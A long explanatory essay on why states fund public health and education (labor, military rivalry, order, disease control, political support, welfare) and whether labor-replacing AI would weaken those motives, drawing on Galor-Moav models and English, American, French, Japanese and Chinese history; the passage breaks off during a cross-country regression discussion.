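# Would states still pay for citizens' health and education if they no longer needed their labor?

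## The motives behind public spending on health and education

Governments in rich countries pay for most schooling and much of the medical care, as well as sewers, clean water, vaccination, pensions and support for people without work. *Provision* here means all such services and support that a state funds or supplies for its population. Provision on this scale is fairly recent. European states began to take charge of primary schools in the early nineteenth century, mostly before they were democracies, so the wish to please poor voters cannot fully explain it. Historians and economists have proposed several other explanations, many of which depend on the state's need for workers, taxpayers or soldiers. This raises the question of what would happen to provision if that need disappeared.

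### A school and a clinic in one village

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a primary school and a clinic in a village of farm laborers that has neither. The teacher and the nurse will cost money every year, and the villagers are too poor to pay them. The government, or the *elite* (the people who control or strongly influence what a state spends), might gain several things:

- More output and more tax. Children who learn to read and count, and adults who lose fewer days to malaria, produce more. The state taxes part of the extra, and landowners and employers keep part of it as profit. This is the *labor motive*.
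- Soldiers. Recruits who grew up healthy can march further, and recruits who can read can follow written orders.
- Order. A teacher has years in which to tell children to respect property, the police and the ruler, and they may grow up less inclined to riot.
- Protection from disease. Cholera in the village can reach the capital.
- Political support. Villagers may vote for the government that built the clinic. Where nobody votes, they may at least refuse to help its enemies. Political scientists call this second kind of bargain *co-optation*: giving people benefits so that they do not support the regime's opponents.
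- The villagers' own good. Officials may simply think that children should not die of diarrhea and should be able to read.

Only the labor motive requires citizens' work to have economic value. The military motive depends on armies needing people. A young man whom no employer would hire can still serve as a soldier, but a state that fights with machines has less use for him. A state has reason to spend on keeping order if its citizens could be dangerous, and idle citizens may be more dangerous than busy ones. It has reason to spend on controlling disease as long as citizens can be contagious, and on winning their political support as long as they can vote a government out or help to overthrow it. Spending out of concern for citizens' own good doesn't depend on anything they can do, but it does require leaders who care enough to pay.

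Some motives for public spending on health and education that do not depend directly on citizens' labor may still depend on it indirectly. A government may court farm laborers partly because they can refuse to bring in the harvest. If machines can do that work, the government has one less reason to court them, even if they keep their votes. Similarly, a landowner's children can catch measles from the cook. A household with no cook is a little safer from disease in the village, so the landowner has less reason to support public health spending there.

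### Investment and consumption

Economists use the term *human capital* for the health, knowledge and skills that make a person more productive. Schools and clinics both add to it. If machines did workers' jobs for less money, they would be just as healthy and literate as before, but their health and literacy would lose their market value.

Some invented numbers make the labor motive easier to see. Say the school costs the state 10,000 coins per child in all, and raises the child's later earnings by 1,000 coins a year for 40 years. Leaving interest aside, that is 40,000 coins of extra earnings, four times the cost. For the village, the school is an excellent investment. But if the state takes a fifth of earnings in tax, the treasury collects only 8,000 coins and loses 2,000 on every child. Now suppose that the ministers own the surrounding estates, and that each schooled worker adds 100 coins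 a year to their profits. That makes another 4,000, and treasury and estates together come out 2,000 ahead. (Interest would shrink all these returns, since most of them arrive decades after the bill.)

In general, the labor motive is enough to justify the school by itself when

$$T(t\,\Delta w + \Delta \pi) > C,$$

where $C$ is the cost per child, $T$ the length of a working life in years, $t$ the tax rate, $\Delta w$ the yearly gain in earnings and $\Delta \pi$ the yearly gain in the elite's profits. The villagers' own after-tax gain appears nowhere in it. A purely self-interested elite will therefore skip some schools that would have been well worth building for the people in them. And if nobody needs the villagers' work, $\Delta w$ and $\Delta \pi$ are both zero, the left side is zero, and the whole cost has to find some other justification. It may well find one. That depends on how much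 the remaining motives are worth to the people who decide, and the formula has nothing to offer on that.

Spending is *investment* when the payer expects a later return from it, and *consumption* when it buys something the payer values for its own sake. Vaccinating a child who will work for 40 years can be either or both. A hip replacement for a retired woman of 85 is almost entirely consumption, and rich states pay for many such operations. Investment also covers more than the labor motive, because obedience and military strength are returns too.

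The distinction between investment and consumption matters because the two should respond differently to machines that make a country richer and its workers redundant. The state would lose its reason to invest in workers, but it could spend more on health and education as consumption, since a richer country can afford more of whatever it values. Public budgets do not separate the two. For example, the same nurse's salary pays for setting a worker's broken arm and for comforting an elderly patient in the last month of life.

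### What states spend now, and how much income comes from work

Spending on schools below university level in 2022 was 3.5 percent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces in a year) in the United States, 4.0 percent in the United Kingdom and 4.2 percent in South Korea, according to *Expenditure on educational institutions as a percentage of GDP*, a table from the German federal research ministry (BMFTR). The table gives an average of 3.6 percent in 2020 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments supply most of the money at this level. Public and private spending on education, including universities, ranges from 3 percent to more than 8 percent of GDP, according to the OECD. Governments and compulsory insurance schemes in rich countries spend more on health care, very roughly 7 percent of GDP on average, and a large part of it is for people past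 working age.

Such shares are a poor guide to how much a government cares, or why. The measure in Our World in Data's *Public spending on education as a share of GDP* (2026) includes salaries, textbooks, repairs, new classrooms and foreign aid that passes through the budget. A high figure may reflect political commitment, but it doesn't necessarily mean more money per pupil or better results. According to the OECD, Luxembourg spends a lot on each student, but its spending looks smaller as a share of GDP because its GDP is so large. An oil exporter's share can look small for the same reason. The shares can also change quickly. In the German ministry's table, Turkey's fell from 3.2 percent in 2020 to 2.1 percent in 2022 while South Korea's rose from 3.5 to 4.2, much faster than either country's need for workers can have changed.

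The *labor share* gives a rough idea of how much a state's revenue depends on its people's work. It is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or resources. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) puts wages and benefits on one side of this split, and corporate profits, dividends, rents and interest on the other.

Workers' share of income in the United States has been shrinking. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (the sum of all incomes from production) in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The share was 51.4 percent a year earlier and 58 percent in 1980, according to Fortune (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*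 (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The other half does not all go to owners of capital. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn by letting their own homes, according to ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Rental income grew by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, against 68 percent for wages and salaries. ITIF attributes the growth in rental income to a housing shortage. The title figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) comes from a separate measure, which is also at a record low. The international series in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* also counts what self-employed people earn by their work. A smaller share of a growing total need not mean less money.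 Real gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the same third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

About half of American income still comes from pay for work, whichever measure is used, so a government funded by taxes has an interest in keeping workers healthy and competent. *Labor-replacing AI*, meaning AI that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, would push labor's share of income far below its lowest recorded level in the United States.

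Some states, called *rentier states*, have been in a partly similar position for decades because they get most of their revenue from rents rather than from taxing their citizens' work. *Rent* here means income from owning a scarce resource such as oil, earned with little of the population's labor. If oil revenue funded the government in the example, the 8,000 coins of tax from each schooled villager would hardly matter to it. Some oil-rich states still provide generous health care and education, while others provide almost none.

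### How to tell which motive was at work

Governments seldom act from one motive, and they do not always admit to the one that counted. Researchers therefore look at what decision-makers said, when they acted, whom they served first and what they supplied. Each motive ought to leave somewhat different traces in the last three:

| Motive | When the state acts | Whom it serves first | What it supplies |
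|---|---|---|---|
| Output and tax | When employers lack capable workers | Industrial districts, people of working age | Arithmetic, technical skills, treatment that gets people back to work |
| Soldiers | After a defeat, or as a rival arms | Boys and young men | Physical training, patriotic history, medical care for future recruits |
| Order | After a revolt | Districts that rebelled | Moral and religious lessons, drill in obedience |
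| Protection from disease | During or after an epidemic | Ports and crowded quarters near the rich | Drains, clean water, vaccines |
| Political support | Before an election, or as an opposition movement grows | Groups the government might lose | Benefits that people notice and can credit to the government |
| Citizens' own good | When there is money for it | The poorest and sickest | Whatever people lack most, including care for the dying |

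Officials' stated reasons for this spending are the easiest evidence of motive to find, but also the easiest to misread. A minister who cares about village children may still tell the finance ministry that a school will raise tax revenue, because that argument persuades finance ministries. Private letters and closed debates therefore deserve more trust than speeches. But even an insincere reason shows what the minister thought the audience would fund.

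Dates are harder to fake, but possible causes tend to occur close together. A lost war may lead to a revolt, a new constitution and an empty treasury within two years, so a school law passed in the third year fits several rows of the table. Researchers can track enrollment in many countries before and after each war or revolt, and compare them with countries that had none. They can also search the archives for earlier drafts, because a war cannot have caused a plan that officials wrote before it.

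Comparing villages can help identify a government's motive for building schools when timing alone cannot. A government that builds a school in a village the year after a rebellion may want to restore order, but it may also be acting out of compassion, since rebel villages are often poor and a compassionate government would start with the poor. An equally poor village that stayed quiet helps separate the two explanations. If that village has to wait ten years for its school, compassion was probably not the main motive.

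What schools taught is also evidence of why states funded them. Officials who scheduled four hours of catechism for each hour of arithmetic were probably not trying to train better mechanics. Reading lessons are much weaker evidence of motive, since factory manuals, field orders and prayer books all require literacy. Spending on clinics is similarly ambiguous, because a vaccine protects the child, the child's future employer and the governor's family.

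This evidence mainly concerns why states began to provide health and education. Their reasons for continuing can be different, which may be the biggest difficulty in using the evidence to predict what would happen without labor demand. A king may build a school to discipline the village, and a century later it stays open because the parents vote, the teachers have a union and nobody can imagine the village without it. Proof that a program started because the state needed workers or soldiers is therefore only weak evidence that it would end if the state stopped needing them. Cases in which the original motive disappeared are stronger evidence, but there are few of them.

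### The claim that provision would wither

The pessimistic argument, one version of which is called the intelligence curse, is that states and elites pay for schools and clinics largely because healthy, educated people produce output that can be taxed or turned into profit, and because people whose work is needed can bargain for more. On this view, labor-replacing AI would remove both reasons. Governments would get their revenue from the owners of AI systems, much as rentier states get theirs from oil, and money spent on a village school would bring in less than the same amount spent on data centers or power plants. Governments that kept paying for the school would fall behind rivals that did not, so provision would shrink, perhaps slowly, even if no one decided to abandon the villagers and even if the country had become far richer. The argument requires rulers to respond to returns, but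 not to be cruel. It also requires that the other motives were always minor, or that they fade along with the need for labor, as the military motive might if machines also did the fighting.

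## Employers' need for skilled workers

The labor motive has a fairly exact theory, at least for schools. In *Das Human-Kapital*, Galor and Moav (2006) argue that nineteenth-century factory owners came to support mass public schooling because machines were more profitable when educated people worked with them. On their account, owners kept their profits up by paying for schools, and workers' descendants eventually earned enough to save and own capital themselves, whereas Karl Marx had expected falling profits to end in a fight between owners and workers. The model includes a precise condition for when owners will pay, so readers can change an assumption and see whether owners stop.

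### When factory owners will pay

The model economy makes a single good from physical capital $K$ (machines and buildings) and human capital $H$:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} H^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The remaining $1-\alpha$ goes to labor. Machines and skills are complements, so more of one makes the other more productive. Without human capital, machines produce nothing.

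In the model, each person spends one period of life at school and the next at work. At the start, a few capitalists own all the wealth, and workers consume everything they earn. The capitalists leave an amount $B$ to their children. The state can tax a fraction of $B$ to fund free schools, and the rest becomes the next period's machines. A person with no schooling has one unit of human capital. The first unit of school spending per child adds human capital at the rate $\gamma$, and each further unit adds less than the one before.

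Now move one coin from machines to schools. In a machine it would have earned the return on capital, $r$. In a school it produces $\gamma$ units of human capital, each of which earns the wage $w$. Writing $k = K/H$ for capital per unit of human capital, the two rates are

$$r = \alpha A k^{\alpha-1}, \qquad w = (1-\alpha) A k^{\alpha}.$$

Schooling is the better use of the coin when $\gamma w > r$, which simplifies to

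$$k > \tilde{k} = \frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\gamma}.$$

Owners benefit from workers' schooling even though workers collect most of the extra wages. In this economy, owners as a group always receive the same fraction of output, so whatever raises output most also raises their income most. They give up some machines, but better-schooled workers make the remaining ones earn enough extra to cover the loss. Owners and workers therefore want the same school tax, so it doesn't matter who has the vote.

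Suppose $\alpha$ is 1/3 and $\gamma$ is 1, so that $\tilde{k}$ is 0.5, and owners put a tenth of their capital into schools. If they start with 1 unit of capital per unit of human capital, output rises by about 3 percent, and their own income rises with it. If they start with only 0.25 units, output and their income both fall by about 2 percent. Machines are so scarce in this poorer economy that owners earn more by putting all their capital into machines than by spending some of it on schools.

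The threshold rises steeply as the labor share shrinks. With $\gamma$ still at 1, it is 9 when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and 99 when $\alpha$ is 0.99. So if workers received only 1 percent of income, capital per unit of human capital would have to be about 200 times as high as in the first case before owners would pay for a school. But owners keep saving, so capital grows and can still cross a higher threshold. A high $\alpha$ helps a little, since the return on capital then falls more slowly as capital accumulates. Galor and Moav assume technology productive enough for the economy to cross the threshold. In a less productive economy, growth could stall below it, and owners would never pay for schools.

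Galor and Moav's model is relevant to forecasts that labor's share of income will vanish. In the model, a very small labor share delays public schooling but does not rule it out, because using the machines still requires some workers.

Employers who need skilled workers have reasons to want the state to run schools for everyone. Poor families cannot borrow against their children's future wages, so without public money they buy too little schooling. Individual employers will not make up the difference, because a worker who learns at one firm's expense can leave for another. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that if manufacturers set up schools, others would reap the benefit. Owners also get more for their money by teaching many children a little than by teaching a few a lot, since each additional year adds less to a child's skill. Mass schooling also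 helps reveal talent, and some manufacturers wanted universal education so that they could see which workers responded to it and make them foremen.

### When machines replace people

Galor and Moav mention in a footnote that the agreement between owners and workers depends on their choice of production function. If machines could substitute for skill more easily, the poor would want a higher school tax than the rich. They do not work out the extreme case, in which machines can do everything people do. The following variant is an illustration and not part of their paper. Let output be

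$$Y = A(K + qH),$$

so that one unit of human capital does the work of $q$ units of machinery. An extra machine now adds $A$ to output whether the population consists of engineers or of people who cannot read. The return on capital is $A$, and $H$ appears nowhere in it. Owners gain nothing from other people's schooling.

Schooling might still be a good investment for the country. If $q\gamma$ is 2, a coin spent on schools adds twice as much to output as a coin spent on machines, but the people who attended get the whole gain. If owners make up 5 percent of the population and use the same public schools, about 5 percent of their tax comes back to their own families as education, and they come out ahead only if $q\gamma$ is above 20. They would do better to hire tutors for their own children. For any value between 1 and 20, schools would make the country richer and its owners poorer, a conflict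 that doesn't arise in the original model.

A treasury that taxes wages could still have a reason to fund the schools, because in the formula for the village school the pupils' extra earnings $\Delta w$ remain above zero even though the elite's extra profit $\Delta\pi$ is now zero. But labor-replacing AI would push $q$ toward zero, and then $\Delta w$ would disappear too.

Actual economies lie between the two equations, and the same machine can replace one worker while making another more valuable. The talent argument might hold longest. If a few exceptional people still added something that machines could not, owners might pay to school many children to find them. It is hard to say how much schooling that would justify, but it would probably be far less than rich countries now provide.

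### England schooled late, Prussia early

England industrialized first, yet its national school system came nearly half a century after those on the Continent, which seems hard to reconcile with the theory that employers' need for skilled workers produced mass schooling. Prussia had made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, before it had much industry. According to *Landed elites and education provision in England* (Goñi, 2022), about 30 percent of people in England were illiterate in the mid-nineteenth century, against 20 percent in Prussia. The English state spent £250,000 on education in 1861, while Prussia, a smaller country, had spent £600,000 thirty years earlier.

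Galor and Moav divide the Industrial Revolution into two phases. In the first, up to about 1830 in England, factories could run on illiterate labor. As late as 1841, only 4.9 percent of male workers had jobs that strictly required reading. States that built schools in this period did so for religious reasons, for national unity, for military strength or, as in Prussia, partly to produce obedient subjects, so the amount of schooling had little to do with how much industry a country had. In the second phase, employers needed skilled workers and lobbied for schools. British manufacturers were alarmed by the Paris Exhibition of 1867, where they dominated only 10 of 90 classes of goods, and a juror blamed the lack of industrial education. Three years later William Forster, the minister responsible for the 1870 Education Act, told the House of Commons that the country's "industrial prosperity"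 depended on elementary schools. The share of English children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870 and 74 percent in 1900.

This answer works well for England. An economy below the threshold should have factories and no state schools, which is roughly what early industrial England had. For Prussia the answer is more of a concession, because if Prussian rulers could build mass schooling for reasons unconnected with industry, employers' demand was not necessary for it. France supports the same conclusion, since about half of its children aged 5 to 14 were already in primary school by 1850. At most, employers' demand explains why England caught up and why Continental schools later taught more science and technical subjects.

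Even in the second phase, other things were changing at the same time. Galor and Moav reject the idea that workers used their votes to get schools, because the 1870 Act came 14 years before working-class voters became the majority in all urban counties. But Parliament had nearly doubled the electorate in 1867, and Goñi reports that Liberals backed the 1870 Act partly to educate the new voters. The wage evidence is also inconclusive. If employers were competing harder for skilled workers, one might expect skilled pay to rise faster than unskilled pay, but in England the gap stayed about the same. Galor and Moav reply that schools were producing more skilled workers just as demand for them rose. This is plausible, but it means the wage data can't be used to confirm that demand rose.

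### The vote on the 1902 Education Act

Votes in Parliament offer a sharper test, because they allow a comparison between places that needed skilled workers and places that did not, under the same government and in the same year. The Balfour Act of 1902 consolidated the national school system and created publicly supported secondary schools. Galor and Moav collected the final vote of each member of Parliament (MP), counting anyone missing from the voting lists as abstaining. Of 562 members, 221 voted yes, 115 voted no and 226 abstained. Galor and Moav then tested whether MPs from counties with more employment in skill-intensive occupations were more likely to support the Act. They used an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes (here no, abstain and yes), on 455 Liberal and Conservative MPs.

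| What the regression also controls for | Coefficient on skill-intensive employment | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| County income per person | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| + share of non-conformists (Protestants outside the Church of England) | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| + Scotland and Wales | 4.26 | 3.20 |
| + the MP's party | 2.62 | 1.93 |
| + share of population in towns | 2.62 | 1.94 |

The association is positive in every regression, as the theory predicts, but it shrinks by more than half across them and is significant only at the 10 percent level once party is included. Party mattered far more. The coefficient for being a Liberal is −1.74, more than six times the size of the effect of a 10-point difference in a county's skilled employment.

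Galor and Moav think that controlling for party removes part of the effect they are looking for, because skill-intensive counties were more likely to elect Conservatives, and Conservatives supported the Act. That would be right if voters there chose Conservatives for their schools policy, but they could have had many other reasons. Conservatives also had another reason to support the Act, which gave the Anglican Church a role in education. A better argument for Galor and Moav's reading is that the same employment measure did not predict votes on an income tax bill that year, so MPs from skill-intensive counties were not simply voting alike on everything.

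The measure may be the bigger weakness, because its "skill-intensive" group includes shops and distribution, banking, insurance and the professions as well as mechanical and electrical engineering. A county with many bank clerks and solicitors might have favored secondary schools because those parents wanted places for their own children. So although the vote is decent evidence that MPs from skilled counties favored more schooling, the evidence that employers were the reason is rather weak.

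### Landowners who needed cheap labor

If owners pay for schools when they need skilled workers, owners who need only unskilled workers should refuse to pay. *Inequality in Land Ownership, the Emergence of Human Capital Promoting Institutions* (Galor, Moav and Vollrath, 2008) extends the theory to an economy with farms as well as factories. In this model, schooling makes people more productive in factories but not in fields. Landowners therefore lose when laborers are educated, because the laborers leave for town, which raises farm wages and lowers the rent that land earns. Frederick II of Prussia worried in 1779 that peasants who learned too much would "run off to the cities to become secretaries."

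A landowner with $x$ acres and $b$ in industrial capital gains from public schools only if

$$(w_1 - w_0) + b\,[(1-\tau)r_1 - r_0] > x\,(\rho_0 - \rho_1),$$

where $w$ is the wage, $r$ the return on capital, $\rho$ the rent per acre and $\tau$ the school tax, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with public schools. On the left are the landowner's gains as a worker and as an investor, and on the right is the lost rent. A farmer with ten acres lives largely by work and gains. An aristocrat with ten thousand acres and no factory shares loses heavily. Opposition should therefore be fiercest where a few people own most of the land, and it should fade as landowners move their money into industry.

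Galor and colleagues tested this on 41 American states between 1880 and 1940, when the country was building public high schools. In 1900, Alabama spent $3.16 per child on education and Massachusetts spent $44.57, in 1920 dollars. Comparing changes within states over time, they found that when the largest farms' share of the land fell by ten percentage points, spending per child was 21 to 27 percent higher in the following period. To get closer to cause and effect, they used the fall in the price of cotton relative to corn, which broke up large holdings in states whose climate suited cotton but had little effect elsewhere. This method gave a somewhat larger estimated effect.

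Race complicates the American result. Many Southern states kept Black children out of public schools or severely underfunded their schools, and these were also the cotton states. Galor and colleagues controlled for changes in the Black share of the population, but that doesn't capture changes in how badly a state treated Black pupils.

England provides a test without that difficulty. The 1870 Education Act let local School Boards tax property to build schools, and Goñi collected the tax rates that 1,387 boards set between 1873 and 1878, which averaged 2.5 percent. In areas where the average great landowner held about 4,200 more acres (one standard deviation), the rate was lower by 0.2 percentage points, or about 8 percent. The board around Macclesfield, where great landowners held 11,700 acres on average, charged 0.96 percent, compared with 3.3 percent around Cottenham, where they held 5,000.

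Large estates might have grown up in places where schools were unattractive for some other reason, such as poor soil. Goñi therefore also looked at land concentration that dates back to the Norman conquest. After 1066, William the Conqueror gave much of England to 190 Norman nobles, in bigger blocks in some areas than in others, and the areas with the biggest Norman holdings still tended to have the biggest estates in 1870. The land concentration that stems from these grants also predicts lower school taxes.

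Landowners probably resisted funding schools both because they feared losing workers and because they disliked paying tax. The School Boards' tax fell mostly on land, and landowners captured some boards by getting their own candidates elected. Dislike of tax should have been equally strong everywhere, but Goñi found that the negative effect of large estates was stronger near towns of 20,000 people or more, where laborers could most easily leave. This suggests that landowners also feared losing workers. They were not against all teaching, since they gave money to Anglican schools, but these donations did not make up the difference. Counties with more concentrated landownership had fewer teachers, and their pupils did worse in arithmetic.

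Goñi also quotes a historian who says that Conservatives, the party of most great landowners, considered local taxes for paving and sewers legitimate because these raised the value of land. They did not accept local taxes for schools, hospitals and asylums. A self-interested elite would reason in much the same way, paying for whatever made its own assets worth more.

Landowners are the nearest, though imperfect, historical parallel to an elite whose income does not depend on educated people. They still needed laborers, and schooling threatened to make those laborers more expensive or draw them away. Owners of labor-replacing AI would have no workforce to lose, so they would have less reason than a Victorian landlord to oppose schools, but no more reason to pay for them.

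### Health as a way to get more work done

Employers have a similar interest in their workers' health. A well-known example is the campaign against hookworm in the American South, which began around 1910. Hookworms usually enter through the skin of bare feet and feed on blood in the gut, leaving people anemic and tired. In 1902 Charles Stiles, a federal zoologist, called the worm the "Germ of Laziness" and blamed it for the South's poverty (*How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South*). Doctors also made the economic case. In *Hook Worm Eradication*, Sharp (1910) described one of his own farmhands, who lost two months' work to the disease, and a patient whose landlord had sent her for treatment. *Hookworm Disease or Uncinariasis*, an article on East Texas from the same era, set out to calculate the "economic importance" of infected schoolchildren, apart from humanitarian concerns.

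These writers clearly thought the productivity argument was worth making. It is less clear whether it persuaded the people who paid, because much of the money was philanthropic. According to Bleakley and Wasserman, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $1 million, and local health boards then continued the education work and watched for the worm's return.

It is also uncertain whether the campaign delivered the promised output. In *Disease and Development*, Bleakley (2007) reports that surveys found 40 percent of the South's school-aged children infected with hookworm, and that treatment cut the disease almost immediately. He compared areas with many initial infections to areas with few, before and after the campaign, and concluded that it raised school enrollment and, later, adult incomes. In *Comment*, Roodman (2018) rebuilt the analysis with much larger census samples. He found that the worst-infected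 areas had been catching up in schooling and literacy since as early as 1870, four decades before treatment began. Incomes had also begun to converge decades before treatment and kept converging for decades afterwards. Neither trend sped up at a time that would point to the campaign, so the census records do not show that treating hookworm helped, though it may have.

The results held up better for malaria eradication. A companion paper to Roodman's, also titled *Comment*, examined it using the same methods and a plan registered in advance. People born in formerly malarial parts of Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had unusually large gains in earnings after eradication, and people born in such parts of the United States may have as well. So making workers more productive would have been a sound reason for a government to fight malaria, as long as it needed the workers.

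## Military rivalry and the spread of primary schooling

Prussia and Japan both had dangerous enemies, and both made schooling compulsory before they had much industry. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) compared many more countries and found that primary schooling tended to expand where a state faced a *strategic rivalry*, in which two states see each other as competitors, enemies and possible attackers. If fear of a rival was the cause, states had a reason to school ordinary children whether or not anyone wanted to employ them.

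### What a school can do for an army

A long military rivalry might do more for schools than a short war. A government that expects war next spring buys rifles rather than building schools, because a child who starts school at six will not be old enough to fight for about 14 years. Schooling makes military sense only against an enemy who will probably still be dangerous by then.

By the second half of the nineteenth century, armies had more use for soldiers who could read and count. Commanders sent orders by telegraph and moved troops by railway timetable, gunners worked out ranges from printed tables, and a sergeant who couldn't read a map might march his men to the wrong village. Soldiers also needed a common language, because a recruit who spoke only Breton couldn't follow an order in French. School also got children used to obeying a stranger and starting work when a bell rang, and it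 gave teachers several years to tell them that the country was worth dying for.

Most of what these schools taught is also useful outside the army. Employers value punctuality and arithmetic, and police value obedience. In the new Kingdom of Italy, according to an essay from the Library of Social Science (2015), conscription and elementary schools worked together from the start to give people a common Italian identity. The essay adds that most governments of this kind also expected military service to make the masses more docile. So drill and patriotic songs don't prove that officials were thinking mainly about war. Lessons about a lost province or a hated neighbor are better evidence, because they don't make people better factory workers.

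### France after Sedan

France had a plan for mass schooling several years before its military disaster. Victor Duruy, whom Napoleon III appointed education minister in 1863, wanted better school buildings and more technical teaching. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft of the rivalry study, reports that Duruy could not win over the countryside, where the Church had great influence, and that the emperor let the legislature defeat the plan. Most schools remained private, and many were religious. The teacher was a priest or simply someone who could read, and the classroom might be a makeshift room behind a farm. About 7.5 million people, a fifth of the population, spoke only local dialects.

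On September 2, 1870, Prussia and its German allies captured Napoleon III at Sedan. His empire fell, and within months Germany took Alsace and Lorraine. Conservatives and the Church thought God was punishing France for abandoning its traditions, while progressives attributed the defeat to Prussia's better schools. Journalists often repeated that the Prussian schoolteacher was the architect of Sedan. The two camps never agreed on the cause, but a majority now accepted that French schools had to change.

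Enrollment and spending grew faster during the 1870s, funded mostly by local taxes. Jules Ferry, who became education minister in 1879, then put through much of what Duruy had wanted. Ferry abolished fees in public elementary schools in 1881 and made schooling compulsory from six to thirteen in 1882. From 1883, every village with more than twenty school-age children had to have a public school. The state built 17,320 schools, enlarged 5,428 and repaired 8,381. Schools taught pupils from their first day that their first duty was to defend the fatherland. Even gymnastics was supposed to produce good soldiers, and dictation exercises taught children to pay taxes and do military service as well as to spell.

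Primary enrollment in France rose from 1,176 per 10,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 1,430 in 1912, an increase of only about a fifth. Many children were enrolled before the war, but a large number of them never attended. Literacy rose from 80 to 96 percent, and the real improvement was probably larger, because many people counted as literate in 1870 did not understand what they read.

The defeat cannot have caused Duruy's plan, but it probably explains why the same ideas failed in the 1860s and succeeded later. However, the defeat also turned France into a republic, and Ferry's laws came a full decade after Sedan, soon after republicans had gained control of the state. The older explanation, that democracies school the poor because the poor can vote, therefore fits the dates about as well. A third possibility is that elites school people because they fear how those people will vote. In *Nation-Building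 and Education*, Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2021) argue that the threat of democracy gives rulers their strongest incentive to make the population more alike, with mass primary schooling as a main tool. They support this with historical episodes and with correlations from 1925 to 2014 that they call suggestive. Because the defeat gave France both a frightening neighbor and a new electorate, French history alone can't show which mattered more.

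### Japan's schools and China's hundred days

Japan changed its schools without having lost a war. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with warships and demanded that Japan open to trade. The military government signed a treaty the next year, lost the support of many samurai, and fell in 1868. The new leaders, who ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor, feared that European empires would take Japan as they had taken much of Asia. One of them, Kido Koin, studied Europe and America and concluded that mass schooling and mass conscription were both sources of Western power. In 1872 the government declared four years of elementary school compulsory for every child.

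Many families did not want it. Taxpayers rioted against the schools, as they did against the draft, and destroyed at least 2,000 of them, usually by burning. That was nearly a tenth of the total. For the first decade, only 25 to 50 percent of school-age children attended. The government kept going, and the share of school-age children enrolled rose from 28.1 percent in 1873 to 98.1 percent in 1910. (The 2014 draft also puts enrollment at 65 per 10,000 inhabitants in 1876. Next to the figure for 1873, this would mean that only about 2 percent of Japanese were of school age, so one of the two must be wrong. The percentages fit the attendance figures better.)

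Military fear was surely part of the reason for expanding primary schooling, but the evidence that the government only wanted recruits is weak. The law covered girls, although the government could have saved half the money by schooling only boys. Between 1865 and 1910, women's literacy rose from 8 to 68 percent, while men's rose from 35 to 75 percent.

Japan's army was also slow to become a mass army. Conscription began in 1873, but Yamamura (2026) reports in *Conscription and its exemption in 19th Century Japan* that 287,000 of the roughly 320,000 men liable for service in 1879 were exempt. Students, heads of households and officials did not have to serve, and a rich family could buy a son out for 270 yen, more than most people earned in a year. Students at private schools lost their exemption at the end of 1883. At Keio Gijuku, a leading private school in Tokyo, the share of new students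 who were legally heads of a household then rose from about 1 percent to about 13 percent. Some had arranged for a childless relative to adopt them. The children who started school in 1872 only reached military age in the mid-1880s, so the leaders may have been preparing a future army. It seems more likely that they wanted a strong country in general, with engineers, taxpayers and shipyards as well as infantry.

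A state that fears a richer rival needs economic output to pay for its weapons, and schools can raise that output by making workers more productive. In that case, part of the military motive for schooling depends on the need for labor, and that part would disappear if machines did the work, even if the rivalry continued.

China's defeat by Japan in 1895 led to school reforms that lasted about a hundred days. In the summer of 1898, the young Guangxu emperor issued edicts for modern schools in the provinces, a university in Beijing and civil service examinations with less weight on classical essays. In September his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, confined him to the palace, had six reformers executed and canceled most of the edicts, though the university survived. China had at least as much reason as Japan to fear foreign conquest, but many Chinese officials owed their careers to the old examinations,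 and Cixi had grounds to fear that the reformers would push her aside. In the few years after foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, her government adopted much of what she had canceled, and it abolished the examinations in 1905. The foreign threat seems to have produced lasting reform only once the people in power thought that refusing to reform was more dangerous to them than reforming.

### A test with 166 countries

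Three famous cases cannot show how common the pattern is, since historians tend to remember the defeats that led to reforms. Aghion, Jaravel, Persson and Rouzet therefore assembled data on 166 countries between 1830 and 2010. The early decades cover European countries, and most of the others enter only after the Second World War. In simplified form, their main regression is

$$E_{it} = \beta_1 R_{it} + \beta_2 D_{it} + \beta_3 R_{it}D_{it} + \text{controls} + c_i + y_t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

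$E_{it}$ is the number of primary pupils in country $i$ and year $t$, as a percentage of the whole population. $R_{it}$ is 1 if the country has a strategic rival that year and 0 otherwise. $D_{it}$ is the country's score on Polity IV, a database that rates how democratic governments are. The term $c_i$ accounts for fixed characteristics of a country, such as its religion or terrain, and $y_t$ accounts for whatever affects all countries in a given year. The estimate therefore depends on whether enrollment rises or falls, relative to other countries, when a country's rivalries begin or end.

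The coding of $R$ depends on how governments saw each other, so two states can be rivals for decades without fighting. This suits the theory, because a government that builds schools out of fear of war does so before the war starts. But someone has to judge what leaders believed, and a rivalry that ended in war is easier to recognize than one that faded away.

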